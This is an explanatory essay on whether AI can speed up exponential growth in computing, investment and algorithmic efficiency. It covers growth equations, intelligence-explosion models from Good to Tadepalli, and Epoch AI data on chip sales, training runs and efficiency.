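# How AI may speed up or slow down exponential trends in computing, finance and resource use

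## Exponential growth and feedback loops

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. Computing capacity, investment and the use of some resources were already growing in roughly this way before artificial intelligence (AI) could affect them. AI now feeds back into these trends by helping engineers write software and design chips, and by earning money that companies spend on more computers. It also competes for electricity and capital, which could become scarce. The question for forecasters is whether AI raises, lowers or does not change these growth rates.

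AI may neither speed up nor slow down an exponential trend. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so the past trend already includes some of this help. Progress also tends to get harder. If AI only makes up for the extra difficulty, it may do a large share of the work while the growth rate stays the same.

### Growth rates, doubling times and elasticities

A growth rate is the gain in a period divided by the level at its start, so 2.5-fold growth is growth of 150 per cent, though it is often misstated as 250 per cent. If a quantity multiplies by a factor F every year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln F, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 2.5-fold growth a year, this gives 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of 3.3-fold a year for AI chips,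 which gives a doubling time of seven months.

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same space, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth curves upwards. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth whose equation gives an infinite value at a finite date. Economists also call this explosive growth, but Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses that phrase for any growth in world output above 30 per cent a year, whether or not it is hyperbolic.

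In a feedback loop, what a system produces becomes an input to its own later growth, as with compound interest. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably have feedback loops and that AI has had them for a long time, so the strength of a loop matters more than its existence. The usual measure of strength is elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If a 1 per cent increase in the capability of a laboratory's AI raises the laboratory's research output by 0.4 per cent, the elasticity of research output with respect to capability is 0.4.

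Diminishing returns to research work against the loop, because each further improvement tends to need more research effort than the last. Cunningham and colleagues review evidence that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1 per cent advance in technology raises the rate of new improvements by well under 1 per cent. Steady growth in those industries has therefore needed ever more research.

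Whether a trend is exponential depends on the unit of measurement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo rating, the standard score of playing strength, has risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, which tracks the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. Before calling a trend exponential, a forecaster has to choose a unit in which "twice as much" is meaningful, such as computations per second or dollars, and use it consistently.

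### One equation, three kinds of growth

A single equation shows how a feedback loop and diminishing returns combine:

dy/dt = y^(1−β)

Here y is the level of whatever is growing, and dy/dt is the amount it gains per year. The exponent 1−β is the elasticity of that gain with respect to y, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as y rises, after subtracting any help from the feedback loop. The equation simplifies a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, y^(−β). As y rises, this rate falls if β is positive, stays constant if β is zero, and increases if β is negative.

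Suppose y starts at 1. The growth rate at that moment is 100 per cent a year in every case, but the paths separate at once:

| β | Years from 1 to 2 | Years from 2 to 4 | Years from 4 to 8 | Growth rate at y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 50% a year |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% a year |
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 200% a year |

Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5, that factor is 1.41 and the solution is y = (1 + t/2)², which grows forever but at an ever lower percentage rate. With β = −0.5, the factor is 0.71 and the solution is y = 1/(1 − t/2)². The doubling times then shrink as a geometric series, 0.59 + 0.41 + 0.29 + …, which sums to exactly 2 years, so y doubles infinitely many times before the end of year 2.

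Every row of the table has a feedback loop. With β = 0.5, y gains 1 unit a year when it stands at 1 and 2 units a year when it stands at 4, so growth in y increases its later gains. But the yearly gain only doubles while y quadruples, so the percentage growth rate halves. A feedback loop accelerates percentage growth only if the elasticity 1−β exceeds one. If it does so while outside inputs such as researchers and chips stay fixed, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

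This account makes exponential growth seem unlikely, because it requires β to be exactly zero, a case Cunningham and colleagues call a "knife-edge". Yet exponential trends are common, partly because outside inputs rarely stay fixed. A technology with strong diminishing returns can still grow at a constant percentage rate for decades if the number of people working on it also grows exponentially. Steady exponential growth is therefore no evidence that the loop by itself has an elasticity of one.

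### From Good to Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good stated the classic argument for runaway growth in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good's premise establishes a feedback loop but not the elasticity, and Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop. For example, suppose a machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

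Equations came twenty years later. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined AI systems joining the community of computer scientists. With only the human community at work, he assumed, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every four years, and the pace of doubling is proportional to the number of researchers. If c is the size of the community, with 1 as its human size, his assumptions combine into

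dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

where A = 0.173 reproduces the four-year doubling. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the outset to match the human community. With R = 0.1 the community becomes infinite after about 11 years. Ten times the spending brings the date forward only to about four and a half years, because most of the speed comes from the loop.

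When c is large, the equation behaves like c², an elasticity of 2, which is β = −1 in the notation above. This follows from the assumption that doubling the number of researchers doubles the percentage rate of progress no matter how advanced the technology already is, so Solomonoff's equations leave out diminishing returns. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years.

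In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and claimed that their improvement had accelerated. He found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. His model starts with a feedback loop in which better computers add to knowledge and knowledge makes better computers. This loop alone gives plain exponential growth (β = 0). To make the doubling time shrink, he added exponentially growing spending on computers. He describes this spending as a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes cheaper to use, but in his equations it grows at a rate fixed in advance.

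The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It grows faster than an exponential but stays finite at every date, which no solution of dy/dt = y^(1−β) does. Kurzweil preferred it for that reason. His later appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), shows that any exponent above one leads to an infinity, but sets such exponents aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

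### Long-run economic history

Other writers looked for acceleration in world output over thousands of years. Most of the early figures are guesses based on rough population estimates, but it is clear enough that the economy doubled very slowly in the distant past and doubles quickly now.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of output with three exponentials, each a separate era of steady growth. The hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909. Industry, which was still taking over when he wrote, has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. In this model, growth is superexponential over the whole span but speeds up in jumps. If a fourth mode arrived and outpaced industry by as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors, the world economy would double about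 every two weeks.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, preferred a model of continuous acceleration, which he fitted to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy, while random shocks push it up and down. Growth accelerates because the model adds one link to ordinary economics. The economy reinvests part of its output in technology as well as in labour, capital and skills, and better technology raises the yield of all the rest. In Roodman's illustration, output rises fourfold in the first generation, from 1 to 4, and ninefold in the second, from 4 to 36. When he ran the fitted model forward from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side.

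### Why a good fit does not settle what comes next

Hanson's and Roodman's models both fit past growth well. In Hanson's, growth continues at the industrial rate until a new mode takes over, but in Roodman's, the rate should already be rising.

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) is a clear example of how extrapolating a growth curve can fail. It fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the paper's full title gave the date as Friday 13 November. That date has now passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

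Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still above the curve in 1994. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, as Roodman points out, and was falling, while the curve required 3 per cent by 1994. Population had earlier risen above the curve, and this lead hid the slowdown for a generation. Anyone testing a forecast of this kind should check the growth rate as well as the level, because a slowdown takes time to show in the level.

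For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas, which raised output again. This loop changed when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson argues that this demographic transition explains how world growth could accelerate over 10,000 years while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the past 150 years. No one could have told from population figures before 1960 that the link between output and population was about to weaken. Past data could also fail to show that a link is about to strengthen, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

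Hanson's and Roodman's tests of their own models support the same conclusion. Hanson refitted his models to data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the following century with the actual 37-fold rise in output. A sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The three-mode model, which he prefers and which fits the full record slightly better, predicted only a 22-fold rise. Roodman refitted his model to the data before each date in turn. Actual output was above the 90th percentile of the simulations in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and low relative to the simulations at all four dates since 1990. His model failed to predict either the industrial take-off or the steadiness of recent growth.

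Even if the loop does not change, the regimes can be nearly impossible to tell apart early on. In the equation above, with β at −0.05, 0 and 0.05, y is about 9.0, 8.0 and 7.2 after 2.08 years. A forecaster whose measurements are off by 10 or 15 per cent would struggle to tell which path the data are on. At year 20 the first path reaches infinity, the second 485 million and the third about one million.

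Ord's objection is more basic, because it applies even to perfect data. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the month after. That growth is superexponential, and if it followed dy/dt = y^(1−β), it would have to reach infinity in a finite time. But if the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and always stays finite. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how growth responds to levels that nobody has yet observed, so past data cannot confirm or exclude it without a strong assumption about the form of the equation. Ord would still count a measured elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also consider how that elasticity has been changing and how far the time for one trip round the loop can fall.

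## Measuring how fast computing is growing

A baseline for computing is the growth we would expect if AI continued to influence it as it has so far. Setting a baseline requires choosing a quantity, a unit and a period, because "growth in computing" can refer to at least six trends. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, chips and data centres.

| Quantity | What it measures | Yearly change | Period | Main uncertainty |
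|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | Computation per second that a dollar of hardware buys | Up about 1.2-fold (Nvidia only) | 2022 to 2024 | Rests on assumed chip prices |
| Computing power sold | Capacity of the AI chips sold in a quarter | Up 2.5-fold | Since 2024 | Growth may still be slowing |
| Installed stock | Capacity of all AI chips sold to date | Up 2.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 | Covers a single year |
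| Largest training runs | Computations used to train one frontier model | Up 5-fold (4 to 6) | Since 2020 | Few figures for recent models |
| Price at fixed ability | Cost of running a model that reaches a set score | Down 9-fold to 900-fold | Differs by score | The choice of score |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Inverse of the computation needed for a given ability | Up 2-fold to 10-fold | Differs by study | Method, scale and coverage |

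### Sales and stocks

To measure computing power sold, Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips of each type the main designers sell in a quarter. It converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI found that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 they grew roughly sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

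An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 (90 per cent interval: 2.7 to 4.1) is still widely used. Like the newer estimate, it measures quarterly sales, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, so the two differ mainly in the period they cover. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, an average of 3.35-fold a year. Extending the older figure therefore assumes more surges like the one in 2023. Over three years, sales would grow 36-fold at the older rate, compared with 16-fold at 2.5-fold a year.

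The installed stock adds up past sales, so its growth rate responds to a change in sales only slowly. Suppose sales are 1 unit in 2022, grow sixfold in 2023 and then grow 2.5-fold a year, and ignore both earlier chips and scrapped ones:

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock at year's end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
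| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 2.5-fold | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

Growth in sales drops once, after 2023, but growth in the stock keeps falling for years. A forecaster who compared the stock's 3.1-fold growth in 2024 with the 2.5-fold growth of sales in 2026 would see a slowdown that never happened. A forecaster who looked only at the stock could also underestimate a real slowdown. If sales stopped growing in 2027, the stock would still rise by about 60 per cent that year.

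In this example the last two years of sales make up 86 per cent of the stock. Epoch AI justifies starting its data in 2022 on the same grounds. But it tracks Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, which can distort growth rates. The total of every row in its table of chip sales rises by 73 per cent between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, but Nvidia and Google alone rise by 30 per cent, and the rest of the increase comes from the other three companies entering the table.

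The number of chips is a poor measure of their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of Google-designed chips shipped by the manufacturer Broadcom rose by about 65 per cent in one quarter of 2026, while their computing power doubled. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which happens to match the doubling time in the older estimate of sales. But this record measures something different from sales. It partly reflects how far companies concentrate their chips in one place, and could keep rising for a while even if world sales were flat.

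### Capacity to run AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures count all the AI chips sold to date. Computing capacity is the chips' combined speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Li calculated agent capacity by combining the sales data with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares how well different chips run trained models.

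The two measures differ because the speed of a running model is often limited by how fast data moves rather than by arithmetic. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the hardware must fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the text so far from memory. If the arithmetic units are waiting for this data, faster arithmetic helps little, but faster memory and better links between chips help a lot. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that performance in running models can therefore improve much more than raw speed does.

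Direct tests of agent capacity are new. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays real coding-agent sessions on a computer system to find the largest number of agents the system can run at once while meeting set performance targets. In the first results, according to NVIDIA, its GB300 NVL72 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Epoch AI's figure should be much smaller because it is an average over old and new chips, while NVIDIA's is a best case per unit of power.

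Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while installed computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of computing power became 77 per cent better at running agents. Much of this gain came from newer chips making up more of the stock. That effect fades once newer chips make up most of the stock, until another generation arrives. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The 4.6-fold figure is relevant to how many AI workers the world could run, but it is a poor guide to the long-run trend because it covers only one year.

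Capacity also differs from use. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, May 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts growth at about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for all "notable" models, a wider group that includes non-language models and some models well below the frontier.

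Recent data for both trends are sparse. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate of training computation. The highest estimate rose from about 5 × 10²⁶ computations for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) to about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). That is a 1.9-fold rise in 14 months, while fivefold growth a year would have produced a 6.5-fold rise. Either growth has slowed sharply or the largest recent training runs are among those without an estimate. The public figures are not enough to tell which, so the fivefold trend is a weak baseline for the years after 2025.

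Training runs can grow faster than the world's computing capacity only by using a larger share of it or by lasting longer. With runs growing fivefold a year and capacity 2.5-fold, the share of a year's computing output that a run uses would have to double every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ computations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, the whole stock could have trained GPT-6 Astra in under two days, using about half of one per cent of its yearly output. By this rough calculation, a share that doubles every year from that level would reach 100 per cent in under eight years, though practical limits would stop the doubling earlier.

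### Algorithmic efficiency

If algorithmic efficiency triples, a developer needs a third of the computation to build an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of its yearly growth. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency tripled each year in pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. For the whole process of building a model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it grew 3.5-fold a year, and Ho estimated in 2026 that it grew tenfold a year. Over three years, these rates compound to 27-fold, 43-fold and 1,000-fold.

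The estimates differ partly because the second and third include gains from better training after the pretraining stage, while the first does not. A narrower measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, gives a lower rate. Cunningham and colleagues note that this time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which averages about 2.5-fold a year.

All of these figures express algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that applies to every developer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and removed later improvements one at a time. For each, they measured how much extra computation the network needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor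 of two. Together, and including the move to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the move to Transformers. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. For small models, trained with about 10¹⁶ computations, the total gain may have been only 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work as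 finding gains of 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale.

Measured progress in efficiency depends on how fast computing grows. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers trained with 4.1 times as much computation each year. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year, even though their design never changes. Measured against a slightly simpler Transformer, they are always twice as efficient. The first result implies that the advantage over LSTMs grows as computation to the power ln 1.63 / ln 4.1 = 0.35. If training computation grew only 2.5-fold a year, the measured annual gain would fall from 63 to about 37 per cent.

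The largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extending a fitted line to far larger training runs. The analysis also excludes gains from better data and everything after 2023, so its 2.1-fold figure does not contradict a tenfold estimate for the whole process in 2026. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat growth in computing and in algorithmic efficiency as independent. Forecasters often multiply the two into "effective compute", and the economic model *GATE* (2025) does so while acknowledging that this simplification misses gains that vary with scale. A baseline in which growth in computing slows should probably have growth in algorithmic efficiency slow as well.

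The price of running a model of fixed ability falls faster than any of these measures rises. Epoch AI finds that it falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, no earlier transformative technology became cheaper so quickly at constant performance. The fall reflects cheaper hardware, better algorithms, smaller models and changes in sellers' profit margins, so multiplying it by growth in algorithmic efficiency or performance per dollar would count the same gains twice. It also describes only abilities that models already have. *GATE* notes that algorithmic progress may cut the cost of existing abilities faster than it extends what the best models can do.

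### Splitting growth into spending and performance per dollar

Computing power sold equals spending on chips multiplied by performance per dollar. Separating the two matters because AI can affect spending through the money it earns and performance per dollar through better chip design. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) similarly divided growth in training computation into growth from more efficient hardware and growth from more money and chips.

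If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.45-fold, spending grows 2.5 / 1.45 = 1.72-fold, or 72 per cent. Subtracting the percentages (150 minus 45) gives 105 per cent, which is too high because growth factors multiply rather than add.

Continuous growth rates can be added and subtracted. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so dividing a factor of 2.5 by one of 1.45 becomes 0.916 − 0.372 = 0.544, which converts back to a yearly factor of e^0.544, or 1.72. Economic models usually state growth in this form, and it is easy to misread. When Cunningham and colleagues set the growth of algorithmic efficiency at ln 3, or about 1.10, they mean that it triples each year. A reader who mistakes this for yearly growth of 110 per cent would expect efficiency to grow only 2.1-fold a year, and 41-fold over five years instead of 243-fold.

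Chip makers' revenue can be used to check the 1.72 figure. Xinhua reported in November 2026, in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. The incorrect subtraction gives a figure closer to this doubling than the correct division does, but only by coincidence. If spending on all AI chips doubled while the computing power sold grew 2.5-fold, performance per dollar rose only 1.25-fold.

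Epoch AI's sales table also points to slower growth than 1.45-fold. These are Nvidia's third-quarter sales, calculated from the Epoch AI estimates and assumed prices:

| Third quarter | H100-equivalents sold | Cost | H100-equivalents per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | $2.7 billion | 27 |
| 2023 | 343,000 | $9.2 billion | 37 |
| 2024 | 832,000 | $23.1 billion | 36 |

In the first year, computing power sold rose 4.6-fold, as spending rose 3.4-fold and performance per dollar rose 1.38-fold. In the second year it rose 2.4-fold, all from higher spending. Performance per dollar jumped as the H100 replaced the older A100. It then stalled because the table gives each chip a fixed price, and fell slightly because Nvidia sold more of the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. Over the two years, performance per dollar grew about 1.15-fold a year. A forecaster will get a much higher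 rate by measuring across a change of chip generation than within one.

Nvidia's revenue could differ from the calculated spending for several other reasons. Nvidia also sells networking equipment and complete systems, and its revenue from these can grow faster than its revenue from chips. The 2.5-fold figure is an average since 2024, while the doubling of revenue covers one year. Nvidia makes only part of the world's AI chips. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, a million dollars bought about 229 H100-equivalents of Google's TPU v6e in 2024, compared with 40 H100s. If Google's share is rising, as Broadcom's shipments suggest, the world's computing capacity can grow faster than the capacity of Nvidia's chips. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips would then have risen by even less than 1.25-fold.

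Checking the estimates against revenue can reveal a poor assumption about prices, but it cannot independently confirm the growth in computing power, because Epoch AI already uses chip makers' earnings reports to estimate their sales. For a baseline that starts in late 2026, 2-fold growth in spending and 1.25-fold growth in performance per dollar fit the evidence better than 1.72-fold and 1.45-fold growth, respectively. Both pairs imply growth in computing power of about 2.5-fold.

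## Writing an equation for AI that improves AI software

A baseline forecast takes growth in algorithmic efficiency as given. Forecasting how AI will change that growth requires an equation for what causes it. Most recent models use Charles Jones's 1995 research equation as a starting point, with AI doing some of the research. Most of the disagreement is about what AI contributes to research, and a small change to that part of the model can turn a feedback loop that fades into one that grows explosively.

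### The research equation

Applied to AI software, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per year.
- R is research effort, measured here as a number of full-time researchers.
- λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort. It is usually below one, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
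- β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.

In the simpler equation dy/dt = y^(1−β), β stood for this difficulty minus any help from the feedback loop. Here β stands for the difficulty alone, and AI's help enters through R.

With illustrative values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.6, a 1 per cent rise in A raises the yearly gain by only 0.4 per cent if effort stays fixed, so the percentage growth rate falls. To keep that rate constant, research effort has to rise 1.8-fold each time efficiency doubles. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort when growth is steady. It equals λ/β, or 1.17.

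### Letting AI supply part of the effort

Now suppose that people and AI systems do the research together:

R = H + KA

H is the number of human researchers. K is the computing power that runs AI researchers, measured so that KA is the number of people they could replace. When efficiency, A, doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. This assumes that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to run models by the same proportion as the computing power needed to train them.

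If AI supplies a share s of the effort, a 1 per cent rise in A raises total effort by s per cent, which raises the yearly gain by λs per cent. Adding the direct effect of A gives the total elasticity:

E = (1 − β) + λs

If E is above one, which means λs > β, progress accelerates even if H and K do not grow. With the illustrative values, this requires AI to supply more than 86 per cent of the effort. If AI does all the research, the condition becomes λ > β, which means the return to research is above one. Ord derives this version.

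Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally. They draw each model as a diagram, with an arrow from every input to whatever it helps to produce and an elasticity attached to every arrow. Their baseline model has a variable C for the capability of AI systems, which depends on A and on T, the computation used in training. Two routes then lead from efficiency to further gains in efficiency:

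- A → dA/dt is the direct effect, with elasticity e₁.
- A → C → dA/dt is the AI loop, with elasticity e₂ on the first arrow and e₃ on the second.

Elasticities multiply along a route. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by e₂ per cent, and each per cent of capability raises the yearly gain by e₃ per cent, the loop contributes e₂e₃. The contributions of separate routes add up, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

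e₁ + e₂e₃ > 1

with people, chips and data held fixed. The scale chosen for C makes no difference here. Replacing C with its square doubles e₂ and halves e₃, which is convenient because researchers have no agreed unit of capability.

The table shows how efficiency grows under four totals. In each row, efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of ln 3 per year, which would triple it in a year if it held. The elasticities and all outside inputs stay fixed.

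| Direct effect + AI loop | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 14 |
| 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 2.8 | 17 | 158 |
| 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 3.0 | 27 | 729 |
| 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 | 3.2 | 55 | 47,000 |

With a total of 0.9, progress slows so gradually that after six years efficiency is still nearly doubling every year. With a total of 1.1, the equation gives an infinite value after 9.1 years. As with the simpler equation, the two paths are hard to tell apart early on.

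*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold as a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. In the example above, the corresponding ratio is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for the fading loop and 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 for the accelerating one. Doubling δ would double the speed of progress in both cases but leave both ratios unchanged, so progress can be fast without self-amplification.

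A feedback loop with E below the threshold of one can still have a large effect if outside inputs keep growing. Suppose the number of human researchers grows by a constant percentage each year. The growth rate of efficiency then settles at this growth rate times the elasticity of progress with respect to human effort, divided by 1 − E. If that elasticity stays the same, raising E from 0.4 to 0.9 makes long-run growth six times as fast, because 1 − E falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

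Adding up the loops works only when a single quantity accumulates. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a model with two, the efficiency of training models and the efficiency of running them. Better-trained models help researchers make models more efficient to run, and that efficiency allows more AI researchers to work on improving training. Suppose the total elasticity of progress with respect to its own level is 0.6 for training and 0.7 for running, so that either kind of progress would fade on its own. Progress then accelerates only if the product of the two cross-effects exceeds (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.7) = 0.12. Cross-effects of 0.5 and 0.4 are enough, because their product is 0.20. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for any number of linked sectors.

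### Cheaper researchers or more able ones

Under the equation R = H + KA, progress that is slowing can later accelerate. Suppose AI supplies 71 per cent of research effort, which gives an AI loop of 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.5 and a total of 0.9. The growth rate falls at first. But rising efficiency adds AI researchers while the number of people stays fixed, so AI's share of the effort rises. Once efficiency has grown 2.4-fold, that share passes 86 per cent and progress begins to accelerate. This happens only because the equation treats people and AI systems as interchangeable.

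Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a model that treats research effort as a single number is badly specified. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, as is the claim that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a much stronger one.

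Ord makes the opposite criticism of the same kind of model. Its AI researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent, so he calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent. The single number can therefore overstate what many weak researchers would achieve and understate what a few outstanding ones would.

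Tadepalli divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the work that a unit of computing power does on the tasks AI has already taken over. Both depend on the level of AI technology, again written A:

- The share of tasks that only people can do is A^(−μ), so μ measures how fast it shrinks.
- The work done per unit of computing power is proportional to A^η.
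- σ, which lies between zero and one, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another.

With people and chips fixed, acceleration has two requirements:

λη > β and λμ/(1−σ) > β

Exceeding one condition does not make up for falling short of the other. Suppose that λ = 0.7 and β = 0.6, as before, and that η = 1, σ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3. The efficiency condition holds, because 0.7 is above 0.6, but the capability condition fails, because 0.7 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.42, which is below 0.6. After a thousandfold rise in A, AI can do 87 per cent of research tasks, and its efficiency on those tasks has also risen a thousandfold. Yet growth is at most 29 per cent of the rate that people achieved at the outset without AI, because the remaining 13 per cent of tasks hold back the whole research effort.

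Now let μ = 1 and η = 0.5, so that capability improves quickly and efficiency slowly. After the same thousandfold rise, AI can do 99.9 per cent of the tasks, but the chips supply only 32 times as much AI labour, while progress has become 63 times harder. If the chips could at first run one AI researcher for every human, growth falls to less than a fifth of its original rate. Automating more tasks spreads the same AI workforce over more work. Efficiency gains supply more researchers, as population growth does in Jones's theory of the wider economy.

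In this model, the strength of the AI loop changes over time, and the weaker side determines it in the long run. A forecaster who measured the loop while the stronger side dominated could find a total above one and wrongly expect the acceleration to last. Separating the two sides also gives forecasters more to measure. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a similar division into the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

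Tadepalli's model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so the problem of the beginners remains there. If an AI system could choose research projects better than any person, the model would treat this only as choosing them more efficiently. It therefore cannot represent runaway progress that comes from better choices of what to study. It also leaves out computing power for experiments, and in it AI never automates every task.

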